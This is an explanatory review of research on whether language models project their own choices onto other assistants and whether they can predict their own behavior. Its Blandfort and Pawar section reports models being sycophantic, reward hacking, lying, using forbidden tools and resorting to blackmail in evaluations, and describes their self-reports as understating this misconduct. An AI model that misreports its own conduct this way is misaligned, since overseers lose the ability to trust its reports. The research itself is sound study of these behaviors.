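The poor guesser with no gap is wrong on every minority item, but it makes just as many errors in the other direction, so the errors cancel out. The coin flipper has the same error rate on minority items as the model in the example, even though its guesses are unrelated to its own choices. The researcher therefore needs the error rates on both the minority items and the rest. The model in the example has an error rate of 50% on minority items and 0% on the rest, while the coin flipper has 50% on both.

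Even a large gap may come from sensible guessing. Suppose a model can estimate that it sides with the majority on 70 of 100 items but cannot identify which ones. Its best strategy is to guess its own choice every time, which makes it right on 70 items. To bring its match rate down to 70%, it would have to guess against its own choice on 30 items at random, and it would then be right on only about 58. The forced-choice format therefore rewards a gap of +30 points.

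A percentage probe removes this incentive because always guessing the average level of support gives an average gap of zero, as in the urn calculation. A positive average gap across a fair range of items is therefore better evidence of overestimation than a forced-choice gap of the same size.

The errors may also have nothing to do with the model's own choice, because some items have a majority choice that most models would fail to predict. To check, the researcher can ask a second model, one that chose with the majority on the same items, to predict what most assistants would choose. If it makes the same wrong guess on 12 of the 15 items in the example, the first model's choice probably had little to do with those 12 errors. This comparison uses the relative measure from the human studies, with models in place of students.

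The number of minority items limits how precise the result can be. With 15 errors on 30 independent items, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 33% to 67%. If a model agreed with the panel on 95% of items, the researcher would need 600 items to find 30 minority ones. Choosing disputed items would save work, but the overall gap would no longer represent a normal range of choices.

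### Studies that ask both questions

No one appears to have published a match rate or consensus gap for models' guesses about other AI assistants, but some researchers have collected much of the necessary data for other purposes.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Consensus is Not Verification*, which includes all three measurements. They asked whether polling several models gives more truthful answers than asking one. They gave five open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba 335 yes-or-no or true-or-false questions. Of these, 35 were expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and the rest were 100 each on factual knowledge, common sense and forecasting.

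Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. In separate prompts, it answered "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" and then estimated the percentage that would answer NO. Across the benchmarks, these estimates predicted the panel's votes much better than the models' stated confidence predicted whether their own answers were correct.

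Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models are better at predicting what other models will say than at identifying what is true. This doesn't rule out projection, because the models often agreed with each other, even on wrong answers, and a model that assumed others would answer as it did would often have been right. The published results don't break down the estimates by the model's own answer or report minority items separately, so they give neither a match rate nor a gap.

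One of the polling methods they tested, the Surprisingly Popular rule, relies on the kind of difference in predictions that projection produces. It selects the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. In their illustration, 80% of people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% of people to agree, overestimating their support by 15 points. The 20% who know better correctly expect 80% to get it wrong. The average prediction for the wrong answer is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%, which is more than the 80% it receives, so the rule selects the right answer.

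The rule worked badly on the expert-level questions, where choosing the answer that got *fewer* votes than predicted was right 80% of the time. Since most votes on these questions were wrong, this suggests that the models usually underestimated the vote for the popular wrong answer. If the models that chose it had greatly overestimated how many others would, the average prediction would more likely have been too high.

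This result is weak evidence against a large false consensus effect. It comes from only 35 questions, and the average includes estimates from models on both sides. When nearly all votes go to one answer, models can't overestimate its share by much. The researchers also counted any missing estimate as 50%, which would lower the average further.

Another limitation is that the questions have correct answers. A model that thinks YES is correct has good reason to expect other models to say YES, whatever it knows about its own tendencies. Choices without a correct answer would make it easier to tell which of these a prediction is based on. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that results from their yes-or-no format may not carry over to open-ended answers and that their forecasting set is small. They also always asked about YES before NO, and a fixed order can itself create matches.

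Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used questions that are closer to free choices. They adapted 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told a model either to choose an answer ("pick") or to guess what another randomly paired participant would choose ("guess"). They ran each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random answer orders, and tested more than 20 models.

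They measured how concentrated the answers were, not whether a model's guess matched its own pick. Their coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, it is

CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

If seven of ten players choose A and three choose B, the index is (42 + 6)/90, or about 0.53. The index can't be converted into a match rate, because if all ten pick A and all ten guess B, the index is 1 under both instructions but the match rate is zero.

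The models agreed with each other more than people did when picking an answer, but the gap narrowed when the task was to guess what "another participant" would choose. This suggests that the guess instruction changed some of the answers, but it doesn't show whether the models projected their own choices onto others. "Another participant" could mean a person, so the models may not have been guessing about AI assistants.

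In Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code-review items under a scoring method in which each voter also predicts the other votes. Every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. Liu attributes this partly to the models' shared training data. The main results cover the accuracy and calibration of the group's verdicts, not whether individual models overestimated how often the others agreed with them.

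Existing data on models' choices could serve as the comparison for a direct test. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to name one member of each of 30 categories, such as a tree or a tool. For cheese, 86% of all answers were cheddar, but Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all four times. Parikh did not ask it which cheese other models would name. If it answered gouda, it would be making the error that false consensus predicts, while cheddar would show that it could predict a choice different from its own.

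## Whether a model can predict its own choice

Parikh's census recorded the cheese that Claude Fable 5 actually named. If a researcher had only asked the model which cheese it would name, a projection probe would have compared one guess with another.

### The favorite-animal test

In December 2025, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel published a small test of whether models can predict their own choices in a blog post, *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*. He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favorite animal, ten times each, always in a new chat. They named the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats, and Gemini chose the dolphin in the other three.

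Schwitzgebel then opened three new chats with each model and began by asking for its *second*-favorite animal. The answer was again the octopus in 11 of the 12 chats. When he then asked for the favorite, the models named crows, ravens or the corvid family eight times and the octopus twice.

In ten of these chats, the model had ranked the octopus second and some other animal first. Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have picked the octopus if he had started by asking for its favorite. Every answer was no or probably not. He also asked how often it would name the octopus as its favorite, and none of the estimates was right.

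| Model | Named the octopus in new chats | Its own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 100% | 0% or close to it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 2% to 25% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 0% or close to it |
| Gemini 3 | 70% | 0% and 30% |

ChatGPT and Grok both tended to name mint chocolate chip as their favorite ice cream flavor. But when they had just named it as their second favorite, they wrongly said they would not name it as their favorite.

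Schwitzgebel asked for these predictions only in chats where the models had already ranked the octopus second, so they may have been trying to stay consistent with that ranking. His test shows that one earlier question can make a model's account of its own choice almost entirely wrong, but it doesn't show how well the models would predict their choices in a new chat.

One possible defense of the models is that "you" refers only to the current conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that a user may be talking to the thread, not to the model behind it. A chat that opens with second favorites might then create a speaker that really prefers crows. Schwitzgebel replies that such a speaker should have said it would not have existed if the first question had been different. Instead, the models answered that they would still have chosen the crow.

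A reader of the blog objected that models have no preferences, so they shouldn't be expected to predict them. Schwitzgebel answered that he was testing whether models can report the answers they would have given, which doesn't require real preferences. He avoided factual questions because a model that can produce the right answer can use it to predict its own reply, without any self-knowledge.

The octopus is less dominant across a wider range of models. In *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models for their favorite animal 113 times each, and 37% of the answers were "octopus". Grok 3 almost always chose the tiger.

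### Training a model to predict itself

Schwitzgebel's models had no special training in self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested whether such training helps, and whether a model can learn to predict itself better than another model can predict it. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

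The researchers first recorded a model's answers to many prompts. For example, given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country, a model might answer "Togo". They then trained the model on questions about those answers, such as what the second character of its response would be. For "Togo", the correct reply is "o". Other questions were about whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

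Asking about a property of the answer prevents the model from ignoring the hypothetical wording and answering the original prompt, as it could if the question were only "What would you say?"

Binder and colleagues called the trained model M1 and trained a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behavior. If the examples were the only source of information, M1 should not consistently predict its own behavior better than M2 does. A consistent advantage would suggest *privileged access*, meaning information about M1 that is available to M1 but not to an outside observer.

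On tasks that neither model had seen in training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting its own behavior, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o's, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

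Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about the new behavior. Where the behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior matched the new version 35.4% of the time and the old version 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would fit its failures to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write. The 2024 version of *Looking Inward* also reports no advantage for self-prediction when the question was whether a user's hints would sway the model's answer.

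The results from before training are more relevant to an ordinary probe, which doesn't train models to predict themselves. Before this training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The other models did no better than this baseline.

### Similarity as an alternative explanation

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its predictions might fit its own behavior best even if it has no privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues did not control for this.

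Their own study used 21 open-weight models, with no extra training. Some were near-twins, versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. If models have privileged access, a model's reports about itself should fit its own behavior better than they fit its near-twin's.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences in which a small difference makes one grammatical and the other not. The direct measure of a model's preference compares the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

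ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

To measure a model's reported preference, ΔMeta, Song and colleagues asked it about the sentences, for example which is better English, and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. When a question showed both sentences, they asked it with the sentences in each order and averaged the results. They then correlated each model's reported preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

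The analysis covered the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. Correlations between models' reports and preferences never exceeded .25, even when both came from the same model. They were generally higher between more similar models, but a model's reports matched its own preferences no better than this trend would predict.

In the second experiment, models had to choose which of two words should come next in a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree. The result was the same as in the first experiment.

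Song and colleagues therefore found no privileged access, but they tested grammar and word prediction, not choices between actions, and they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Their study doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' result, but it shows that beating a dissimilar model is weak evidence of privileged access. On Lindsey's (2026) reading in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models do predict themselves better because they can draw on their own learned concepts, but the experiments don't show that they are aware of their own processing.

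A researcher running a projection probe could use a model's reported choices if they were reliably correct, regardless of how the model produced them.

### Accuracy in the 2026 tests

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, measured how accurately models predict their own behavior, without trying to settle how they make those predictions. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has nine tasks using material on math, coding, safety and social bias. In one task, a model sees a prompt and an edited version, and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. In others, it predicts how often its responses would have a certain feature, or which part of a prompt affects its answer most.

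In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. The edited prompt adds a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one pound less than the problem implies. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. In separate conversations, all three models predicted that the note would not change their answer. Claude's prediction was right for its most common answer, but the other two models' predictions were wrong for theirs.

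Claude Opus 4.7 mispredicted its own choices in other cases. For one problem, it estimated a 92% chance that its code would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did.

Raw accuracy can mislead on such tasks. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule that uses the model's overall tendencies but ignores the particular example. On the resulting skill score, 0 means no better than the rule and 1 is the maximum. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

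Zeng and colleagues then tried to improve self-prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. They trained three fairly small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on examples from about 100 datasets outside the benchmark. Training on a mixture of tasks raised the average skill of all three. Training on one task often improved performance on that task and sometimes on others. A separate program, based on longer conversations, helped Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen worse.

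They doubt that these gains reflect introspection, because models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models could. A trained Qwen model could outperform Llama at estimating how often an edit would change Llama's answer. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage in predicting themselves on the same task, so the evidence is mixed.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with a much wider range of behavior, taken mostly from real user conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether specific edits to a prompt would change each model's behavior. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other learned to predict its own. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data when the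 behavior is so varied.

The untrained models also made one-sided errors. In one test, a user described a personal dispute and gave an opinion on who was at fault. The models then had to say whether their verdict would have been different without that opinion. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. The correct answer was yes in half the cases, so both were right about half the time.

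The most favorable results come from *Me, Myself, and π*, published in March 2026, which tested models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, a model predicted a particular word of its answer to a question, such as the second or third word. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. This is impressive given how many words are possible, but even the best model was wrong in about 40% of cases.

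The ethical-dilemma task is closer to a projection probe. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas with two possible actions and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. They then compared three sets of probabilities: the model's answer after reasoning (*p*), its prediction of that answer (*p*′), and its immediate answer without reasoning (*p*\*). They measured the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

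KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 50% when it answers immediately, predicts that it will give 70% after reasoning, and then gives 80%. The prediction is much closer to the reasoned answer, with a divergence of about 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the immediate answer. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern on average, but its predictions may have drawn on general knowledge of how careful reasoning about a dilemma tends to end rather than knowledge of itself.

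Across the whole benchmark, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it on average (*p* = 0.021). The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own behavior. But they did not control for similarity between models, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

Broader self-descriptions predict behavior inconsistently. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that how far 25 models agreed with statements about their preferences was a poor predictor of what they did in matching scenarios. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks, then, in separate sessions, chose between two tasks and carried one out. They were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher. Self-reports can therefore contain information about choices, but *Strangers to Themselves*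 found only a moderate correlation of 0.24 between predicted and actual behavior, even when models saw the exact test questions.

### Measuring the choice itself

These error rates are high enough to distort a projection probe. In the earlier 100-item example, the match rate was 85% and actual agreement was 70%, a gap of +15 points. Suppose the researcher had asked the model for its choices instead of observing them, and 20% of its reports were wrong.

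If the errors were random, each one would turn a match into a mismatch or the reverse. The expected match rate would be 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71%. Measured agreement with the panel would fall to 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 62%, leaving a gap of only +9 points. In general, a random error rate of *e* multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*e*. At a 50% error rate, about what Karvonen and colleagues' untrained models had on the dispute test, the gap would disappear.

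The errors could also inflate the match rate, as in the earlier table example. If a model answered both questions from the same general idea of what an AI assistant does, the match rate would be 100% whatever the model did when given the task.

A projection probe should therefore sample a model's actual choice repeatedly rather than use the choice it reports. The number of runs needed depends on how consistent the model is. If it chooses X 90% of the time, X will be the most common answer in five runs more than 99% of the time. If it chooses X only 60% of the time, the most common answer in five runs will be the wrong one about 32% of the time. On such items, it is better to run more samples and record the percentage than to treat the model as having one fixed choice.

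The model and the panel should also have the same chance to reason, since a model's immediate answer to a dilemma can differ from its answer after reasoning.

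## Predictions about oneself compared with predictions about assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested whether models' predictions about themselves are specific to them or would fit any assistant. They measured how the models behaved in nine evaluations, asked each model to predict its own behavior, and asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

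A generic-assistant question is about assistants in general, rather than "you" or a named model. It differs slightly from a projection probe, which is about "other assistants", because "assistants in general" can include the model that is answering.

### The sycophancy evaluation

Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model entries from six companies between June and August 2026. Six entries are small or medium-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning off and once with a low level of reasoning.

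One evaluation measures sycophancy, defined here as giving up a correct answer because a user disagrees. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The sycophancy rate for each subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. If a model answers 16 of 20 law questions correctly and then abandons four of those answers, its rate for law is 25%.

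The model predicts these rates in two ways. In a self-report, it gets only a description of the situation and estimates how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. In an item-informed prediction, it gets each question with the user's objection and estimates the probability that it would change its answer. The average over 20 questions is its prediction for the subject. A generic-assistant question uses either version but refers to an assistant in general instead of "you".

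The other evaluations follow the same pattern. They cover:

- knowledge, as the share of MMLU questions a model gets right
- demographic bias in decisions such as loan approvals
- reward hacking, which here means picking a wrong answer because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy when a customer keeps pushing
- handing that customer over to a human
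- blackmail and other harmful acts in scenarios that threaten the model or its goals

### Scoring the predictions

The main score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates. If *y*ᵢ is the measured rate for subject *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted rate, and *ȳ* and *m* are the averages of the measured and predicted rates, then

r = Σ(*ŷ*ᵢ − *m*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*ŷ*ᵢ − *m*)² Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²].

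The correlation is high when a model predicts more sycophancy in the subjects where it is more sycophantic, even if its predictions are too low or too high overall. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in history, 30% in law and 50% in physics, and it predicts 0%, 5% and 10%. Its correlation is +1, although its predictions are 25 points too low on average. Blandfort and Pawar report this error separately, as the average of predicted minus measured rates.

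A model that gives the same prediction for every subject scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this on sycophancy, predicting that it would never change its answer in any subject.

Twelve entries and nine evaluations give 108 combinations, of which 93 count towards the results. In nine of the others, the model never showed the behavior, and in six the measured rates were too noisy to rank. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts using one set of conditions and then scored them once on another set, which had 23 subjects for sycophancy.

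### Whose behavior the predictions fit

The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the measured behavior of the model in question.

| Basis of the prediction | Sycophancy | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Description only: the model about itself | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Description only: the model about assistants in general | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| Description only: other models about themselves | +0.09 | +0.10 |
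| Exact items: the model about itself | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| Exact items: the model about assistants in general | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Exact items: other models about themselves | +0.43 | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.67 | +0.53 |

Predictions improved when models saw the exact items, but not when the question asked about "you" instead of assistants in general. With the items shown, predictions were 0.03 worse for the question about "you" (95% confidence interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better), so any advantage from asking a model about itself is probably small.

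The average of other models' predictions about themselves fitted a model's behavior better than its own predictions did (+0.35 compared with +0.24). Part of this lead may come from averaging, which reduces random error. In a fairer test using single predictions, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's item-informed self-predictions against its own behavior and against every other model's. The correlations averaged +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior, a difference of only 0.02.

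A weak result means little if there was nothing specific to the model to predict. To estimate how much was specific to it, let *r* be the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and let *c* be the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share of reliable variation specific to the model is then about 1 − (*r*/*c*)². For example, if *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.04 for knowledge, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking airline policy.

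Airline policy therefore left the most room for self-knowledge, but item-informed self-predictions reached only +0.11. That evaluation is also hard to forecast because the model saw only the start of what could be a long conversation.

Models didn't gain an advantage from access to their own records either. When models were given some of their own measured rates and predicted the rest, the correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records as an outside analyst, reached +0.28. In a separate comparison of the six smaller models, each predicted about as well from its own record (+0.24) as from another model's (+0.25).

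Larger models did not clearly do better. On four evaluations that suited all the entries, item-informed self-predictions averaged +0.36 for the three leading models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. The uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar used the method of Binder and colleagues to train Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of its own next answer. The model's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured behavior rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Predicting a single answer and accurately reporting how often one behaves in a certain way seem to be separate abilities.

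Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for self-explanations. Models predicted another model's behavior better after reading that model's own explanations than after reading explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Explaining an answer is a different task from forecasting a rate, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

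### Comparing the answers item by item

Two sets of predictions can be equally accurate but differ on individual items. For each of the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar compared the model's prediction about itself with its prediction about assistants in general on the same item, using about 680 items per model in most evaluations.

Models' predictions about themselves agreed only moderately with their predictions about assistants in general. The correlation was 0.70 for demographic bias, 0.44 for knowledge, 0.26 for reward hacking, 0.23 for sycophancy and 0.03 for using a forbidden tool. On 27% of items, a model gave exactly 0% for itself and a higher figure for assistants in general, and on 3% it did the reverse.

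Two features of the wording might explain such differences. In the original questions, the one about the model itself was about how many of 100 situations would lead it to act, while the generic one was about how many of 100 agents would act in one situation. The description before the question also addressed the model as "you", so the model might have answered as if it were in the situation even when the question was about assistants in general.

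Blandfort and Pawar therefore wrote new pairs in which only the subject of the final question changed. One pair kept the second-person description. The other used a third-person description, beginning "An AI assistant answers a multiple-choice [subject] question", so "you" appeared only in the final self-question. The table gives the correlations with measured behavior.

| Description | Final question about | Description only | Exact items |
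|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | You | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| Second person | An assistant in general | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| Third person | You | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| Third person | An assistant in general | +0.06 | +0.38 |

With the exact items and the third-person text, the two questions did equally well, with correlations of +0.37 and +0.38. This is the clearest evidence that "you" adds no useful information. The third-person pair without items also shows no difference, but both correlations are too low for the comparison to tell us much.

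The answers still changed depending on whether the question was about the model itself or a typical assistant. To check whether these changes reflected self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar subtracted each generic answer from the matching self-answer and compared the result with the gap between the model's actual rate and the other models' average. A model that predicts more sycophancy for itself than for a typical assistant in law, and does give in more than other models in law, would produce a positive correlation. The four correlations, one for each wording with and without items, ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and all were compatible with zero.

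### Projection or a shared theory of assistants

Psychologists distinguish between two ways of predicting other people. According to *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, people can use their own mental processes as a model of someone else's, or they can apply general knowledge about how minds work. Only the first, a form of projection, requires reference to oneself, but both can lead to the same prediction.

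A language model could predict that most assistants would ask which table a user means. It may be projecting its own choice onto them, or it may have learned from text that assistants tend to ask clarifying questions. If it also relies on what it learned from text to describe itself, its predictions about itself and about other assistants will match without any projection.

The inference would then run from assistants in general to the self, whereas in people it mostly runs the other way. Krueger (2002), in *On the Reduction of Self-Other Asymmetries*, reviewed evidence that people are far more likely to project their own attributes onto others than to ascribe others' attributes to themselves.

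Blandfort and Pawar favor the shared theory, and much of their evidence fits it. Among the smaller models, self-reports on demographic bias correlated at 0.74 with each other but only 0.35 with the reporting model's own behavior. For knowledge, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.12. Every model gave the same flat denial about using a forbidden tool, although their measured behavior differed.

The persona selection model, Anthropic's account of how AI assistants work, describes a possible source of such a theory. In this account, a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, based on its understanding of that character. Different models could learn similar versions of the character from similar text and describe it when asked what they would do. Anthropic is unsure how complete the account is.

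The low agreement on single items is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation, in which a model looks up one fixed answer for both questions. The reasons models gave suggest why the answers differ. Models tended to answer the question about "you" with a policy, such as "I would not", and the generic question with an estimate of how often assistants do something. The same theory could supply both answers, since it can include how assistants should behave as well as how they usually do.

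One experiment found something close to projection. Blandfort and Pawar showed each of the six smaller models exact MMLU questions and asked it to predict how a named model would score. Predictions about other models correlated +0.21 with the named model's results and +0.28 with the predictor's own, so a model that scored well on a subject tended to predict that others would too.

This result doesn't show that models project their preferences, because MMLU questions have correct answers. It also comes from the conditions that Blandfort and Pawar used to choose prompts. A self-advantage found under those conditions on the same evaluation nearly vanished in the final test.

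The two explanations imply different results for models that behave differently. If models project their own behavior onto others, those that often give in to users should give higher estimates of how often assistants in general give in than those that stand firm. If all models rely on the same theory of how assistants behave, their estimates should be about the same regardless of their own behavior. The relative measure of false consensus would then be near zero, even if the theory were wrong.

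### The flattering bias in self-reports

The word "you" did consistently affect the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, self-reports averaged 15 percentage points below the same model's generic answers. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is not one of the hypotheses they fixed in advance.

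The table shows the average of predicted minus measured rates, in percentage points, for questions with a description only. The differences in the last column come from unrounded figures.

| Evaluation | Self-report | Generic answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 | −6 |
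| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Handing over to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| Knowledge | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| Demographic bias | −2 | −5 | +3 |

Models gave higher rates for themselves than for assistants in general on knowledge, where a high rate reflects well on the model. This suggests that they don't simply give lower numbers for themselves. The large difference for handing customers over to a human is harder to classify as flattering or unflattering, because a handover can be the right decision.

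More explicit descriptions of bad behavior also lowered the self-reports. When the prompt for reward hacking described the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar bias in 24 models. Their self-reported altruism averaged 77.5%, compared with 65.6% in their choices. Eighteen models overstated their altruism by more than five percentage points, and only one understated it by that much.

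Models favor themselves in other ways too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found across 72 experiments that eight models strongly associated positive words with their own names, and that a model told it was a competitor usually favored the competitor instead. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026), a later audit of product recommendations, found a much smaller bias: models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified.

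Models predict less misconduct for themselves than for assistants in general, by 15 points. This difference shows that models describe themselves as better than a typical assistant. It would show false uniqueness only if they also underestimated how well other assistants behave.

The generic column gives a rough measure of how far the models, taken together, overestimated or underestimated the group. Blandfort and Pawar compared each generic answer with the answering model's own rate, but the average of all the models' own rates is also the group's average rate. On sycophancy, the models overestimated how often assistants would give in by 5 points, which is the direction of false uniqueness among models that stand firm. With the exact items, they underestimated it by 1 point.

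On four of the six harmful behaviors, models expected assistants in general to behave better than the group did, though not as well as they claimed to behave themselves. A model that does behave well would then be overestimating how many others act as it does. Together, these figures do not establish false uniqueness.

### The comparison that would measure a consensus gap

None of these averages is a consensus gap, because they do not separate models by their own behavior. The correlations are even less like a consensus gap, because they ignore how high or low the predictions are. The missing comparison is between each model's prediction of how often other assistants behave a certain way and the measured rate, with the model's own behavior recorded separately.

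In this invented example, a panel gives in to the user on 20% of law questions. Two models outside the panel guess how often other assistants would give in. Model A gives in on 60% of the questions, so its usual choice is to give in. Model B gives in on 5%, so its usual choice is to stand firm.

| Basis of the guesses | A's guess | B's guess | A's consensus gap | B's consensus gap | Relative measure |
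|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 35% | 10% | +15 | +10 | +25 |
| A shared but mistaken theory | 35% | 35% | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| A shared and accurate theory | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, B predicts that 90% would stand firm when 80% do, so both models overestimate support for their own choice. In the second row, A makes exactly the same error, but B underestimates support for its own choice. A researcher who tested only A could not tell whether its error came from projection or from a mistaken theory.

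The guesses should also be percentages. If a model guesses 0% for itself and 30% for other assistants, a forced-choice probe would record the same answer for both.

Blandfort and Pawar released their measured rates and the models' predictions, so other researchers could already make part of this comparison. They could check each model's predictions about assistants in general against the other models' rates, and see whether models that give in more often also predict that assistants in general do so more often. The results would still mostly concern misconduct and test questions. In ordinary choices, such as whether to ask which table a user means, neither option is clearly more flattering, so the bias in self-reports may be smaller or absent. Measuring false consensus there would require new items and a panel's real choices on them.

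## How often assistants do choose alike

How often a model is wrong to assume that other assistants would choose as it does depends on how often they actually agree. Nearly all assistants give the same answer to some questions, but their answers to others are split.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's One-Word Census has grown since the version in which Claude Fable 5 kept naming gouda. The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times, each time in a new conversation. The table shows the percentage of all answers that matched the most common one.

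| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | rose | 92% |
| Name a painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

The median share across the 96 prompts was 58%, and on 28 of them a single answer took at least 80%.

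When told "Pick a word", models answered "serendipity" in 372 of 816 responses. The next most common answer, "apple", appeared 44 times. The models gave 122 different words, and "serendipity" ranks 113th among them by frequency in ordinary text. A model that expected others to pick common words would therefore predict their answers poorly.

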